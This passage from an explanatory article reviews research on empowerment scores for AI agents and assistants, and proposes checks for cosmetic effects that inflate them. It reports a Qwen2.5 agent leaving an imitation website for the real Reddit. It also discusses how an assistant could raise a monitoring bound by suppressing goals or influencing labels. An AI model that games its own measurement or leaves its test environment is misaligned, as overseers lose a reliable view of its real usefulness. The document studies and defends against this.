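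Song and colleagues did not test wording that depends on the action, but the same equation implies that such wording would raise the score. Suppose an agent in a text game can push or kick a heavy box, and the game replies either "The box stays put" or "The box does not budge". If the game picks a reply at random, the reply carries no information about the action. If it gives one reply to a push and the other to a kick, and the agent does each half the time, the reply carries one bit, even though neither action moves the box.

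A pretrained text encoder might give the two replies similar lists of numbers because they mean the same thing. But EELMA also adjusts the text encoder during training, and distinguishing the replies would lower the contrastive loss. A designer could freeze the text encoder to discourage this, but this would reduce accuracy. In the reworded grid rooms, freezing it roughly doubled the error, from 0.056 to 0.107 bits. The later networks could still learn to magnify any remaining difference.

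### Agents on websites and with tools

In the two games, EELMA's scores rose and fell with the agents' success. Agents that did not reason step by step before acting had much less empowerment (0.01 bits instead of 0.19 in the grid rooms) and earned lower rewards. The Tower of Hanoi was an especially favourable test because any of the 81 possible arrangements of the disks could be the goal, so no difference between states was cosmetic.

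Websites contain many more differences that do not matter. Song and colleagues ran agents based on four older language models in WebArena, a set of imitation websites. On three of the four sites, the models' empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with their average reward, although each comparison involved only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, which the researchers suggest is because tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

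The reward was larger for tasks that an agent finished quickly, which affects the comparison. These are the results for three of the models on the imitation of Reddit, a discussion site:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the least empowerment. It took almost 20 steps on average when it succeeded, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. The empowerment score would have misled someone who cared only whether the agent finished the job.

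The fourth model, Qwen2.5, did poorly on the same site but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 41% of its attempts, it left the imitation site, often for the real Reddit. It could reach many different pages this way, none of which helped with the task.

Song and colleagues found a clearer problem in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software functions. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline requests, the larger models had more empowerment (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits) and earned more reward. On retail requests, empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models made up various invalid function calls, and the system replied with various error messages. EELMA counted this as influence because the messages depended on the calls.

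This seems to be the closest anyone has come to observing a cosmetic effect raise an empowerment score. It differs somewhat from the case that matters for assistants, because the score measured the agent's own influence and nobody had trained the agent to increase it. The differences between error messages may also have been useful, since an error message can help an agent correct its next call. All three models completed only 3% to 7% of the retail requests, and Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment is a weak indicator of ability when every model is failing.

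Even so, empowerment tracked reward more closely than measures of variety did. When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and website, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.39 with reward. Five simpler measures, such as the number of different pages the agent visited, ranged from −0.38 to 0.16. In the six combinations from τ-bench, the correlation was 0.71 for empowerment and 0.60 for the best of the simpler measures.

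The score also identified an important event that carried no reward. In a version of the shop's administration site, agents had to find a username and password before they could do anything else. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. EELMA's estimates can be negative even though true mutual information cannot. Logging in gives an agent control over many more pages, and the method detected its importance without a list of events to look for.

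### Random environments

Information and useful control can disagree even without cosmetic effects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal revelation and attainment in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could take one of eight actions, each of which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be her goal, and she always chose the action most likely to produce it.

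Their chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor from attainment 0.274 bits.

| Comparison | Same best state | Agreement between full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 57.8% | 0.75 |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 41.8% | 0.62 |
| Empowerment and attainment floor | Not reported | 0.58 |

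The last column uses Kendall's τ, another measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, which may understate it, since two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Most of the misses were also close, since the state with the highest goal revelation was on average in the 98th percentile for empowerment.

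The measures can disagree when every outcome matters. For example, suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, each equally often, and has one action for each. In one state, both actions work 75% of the time and otherwise produce the other outcome. In another, one action always works and the other works half the time. She gets what she wants 75% of the time in both states, so the attainment floor is 0.19 bits in both (ignoring discounting and using an exponent of 1). But empowerment is 0.19 bits in the first state and 0.32 bits in the second, because information depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on how many there are.

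Agreement between the rankings by empowerment and by goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the simulation favoured agreement because it had no variables irrelevant to all the goals, and that adding such variables could reduce the agreement to zero.

### A floor from interaction logs

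Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' other lower bound on goal revelation, the one that a designer can calculate from logs, applies to N equally likely goals, which may overlap. It uses two averages over many periods of use:

- P̄ is the share of periods in which the person attains the goal she is pursuing.
- K̄ is the average number of goals fulfilled in a period, whether or not she was pursuing them.

If someone picked one of the N goals at random after the fact, the events would have fulfilled it with probability K̄/N. The bound compares this rate with P̄:

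goal revelation ≥ d(P̄ ‖ K̄/N), where d(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The proof reduces the whole course of events to whether it fulfilled a given goal. Discarding the other details cannot increase the measured dependence between goals and events, so the result is a lower bound on that dependence.

Suppose there are eight possible goals, the person attains the one she is pursuing 80% of the time, and an average period fulfils 1.6 goals. The chance rate is 1.6/8 = 0.2, and the bound is

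0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits,

out of a possible 3 bits. If she attained her goal only 20% of the time, no more often than chance, the bound would be zero.

A designer has to look at P̄ as well as the bound, because an interface that consistently fails also reveals something about what the person wanted. If it never delivered the goal she was pursuing but still fulfilled 1.6 others on average, the bound would be log₂(8/6.4) = 0.32 bits.

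The calculation requires someone to label which goal the person was pursuing in each period and which goals the events fulfilled. Software can check which goals were fulfilled if the designer defines them precisely, but finding out which goal the person was pursuing may require asking her. The result also depends on the list of goals and on how the designer divides the log into periods.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor an assistant but not to train it, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". In the case above, for example, an average of 0.8 goals that the person is not pursuing at the time are fulfilled each period. An assistant that prevented this would lower K̄ to 0.8 and raise the bound from 1.2 to 1.97 bits. The person would attain her chosen goal no more often than before, and would lose things she might have been glad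 to have. An assistant that could influence the labels would have other ways to raise the bound.

Song and colleagues similarly warn that agents trained to maximize empowerment might game the measure, and recommend using it alongside measures of task success.

### Checking a score for cosmetic effects

These results suggest several checks on an empowerment score. For one, a designer could add a two-way dummy switch that affects nothing but its own position. If a simulated person sets the switch at random while making her usual choice, the information from that choice should rise by one bit. That increase would confirm that the score counts useless control in full.

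The designer should retrain the encoders with the switch present, because an encoder trained without it may not encode it. A dummy lamp that responds to something the person already does is a harder test for effective empowerment, since she may never touch a useless switch.

Another check is to hide some of the variables and recalculate the score. In the retail test, a researcher could replace every error message with the same sentence and retrain EELMA. If the larger models then scored higher, the messages probably caused the reversal. However, hiding variables one at a time can be misleading. If a lamp lights whenever a door opens, hiding only the door leaves the score unchanged, because the lamp still shows whether the door is open. Hiding both would show how much the score depends on them.

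A designer could also repeat the calculation at a coarser resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines "ε-empowerment", which groups outcomes at a stated resolution ε so that the score stays finite. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* gives a formula under which 16 skills in a noiseless simulation carry γ log₂ 16 bits if their paths never share a state after the start. With γ = 0.99, that is 3.96 bits, even if the paths are very close together. That paper prevents this by adding fixed noise to the agent's actions.

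If an assistant's score collapses when the resolution changes from a millimetre to a centimetre, the score depended on tiny differences. But this check would not catch a board of useless switches whose up and down positions are far apart.

The most direct check is to compare the score with people's success in achieving goals. The designer could list goals before looking at any scores, assign them to people at random and record how often they succeed. The designer should repeat this while the assistant trains, because a score that tracks success in ordinary use may stop doing so once an assistant is maximizing it. If the score keeps rising while success on the listed goals stays flat, either the extra information is cosmetic or the list is missing something people want.
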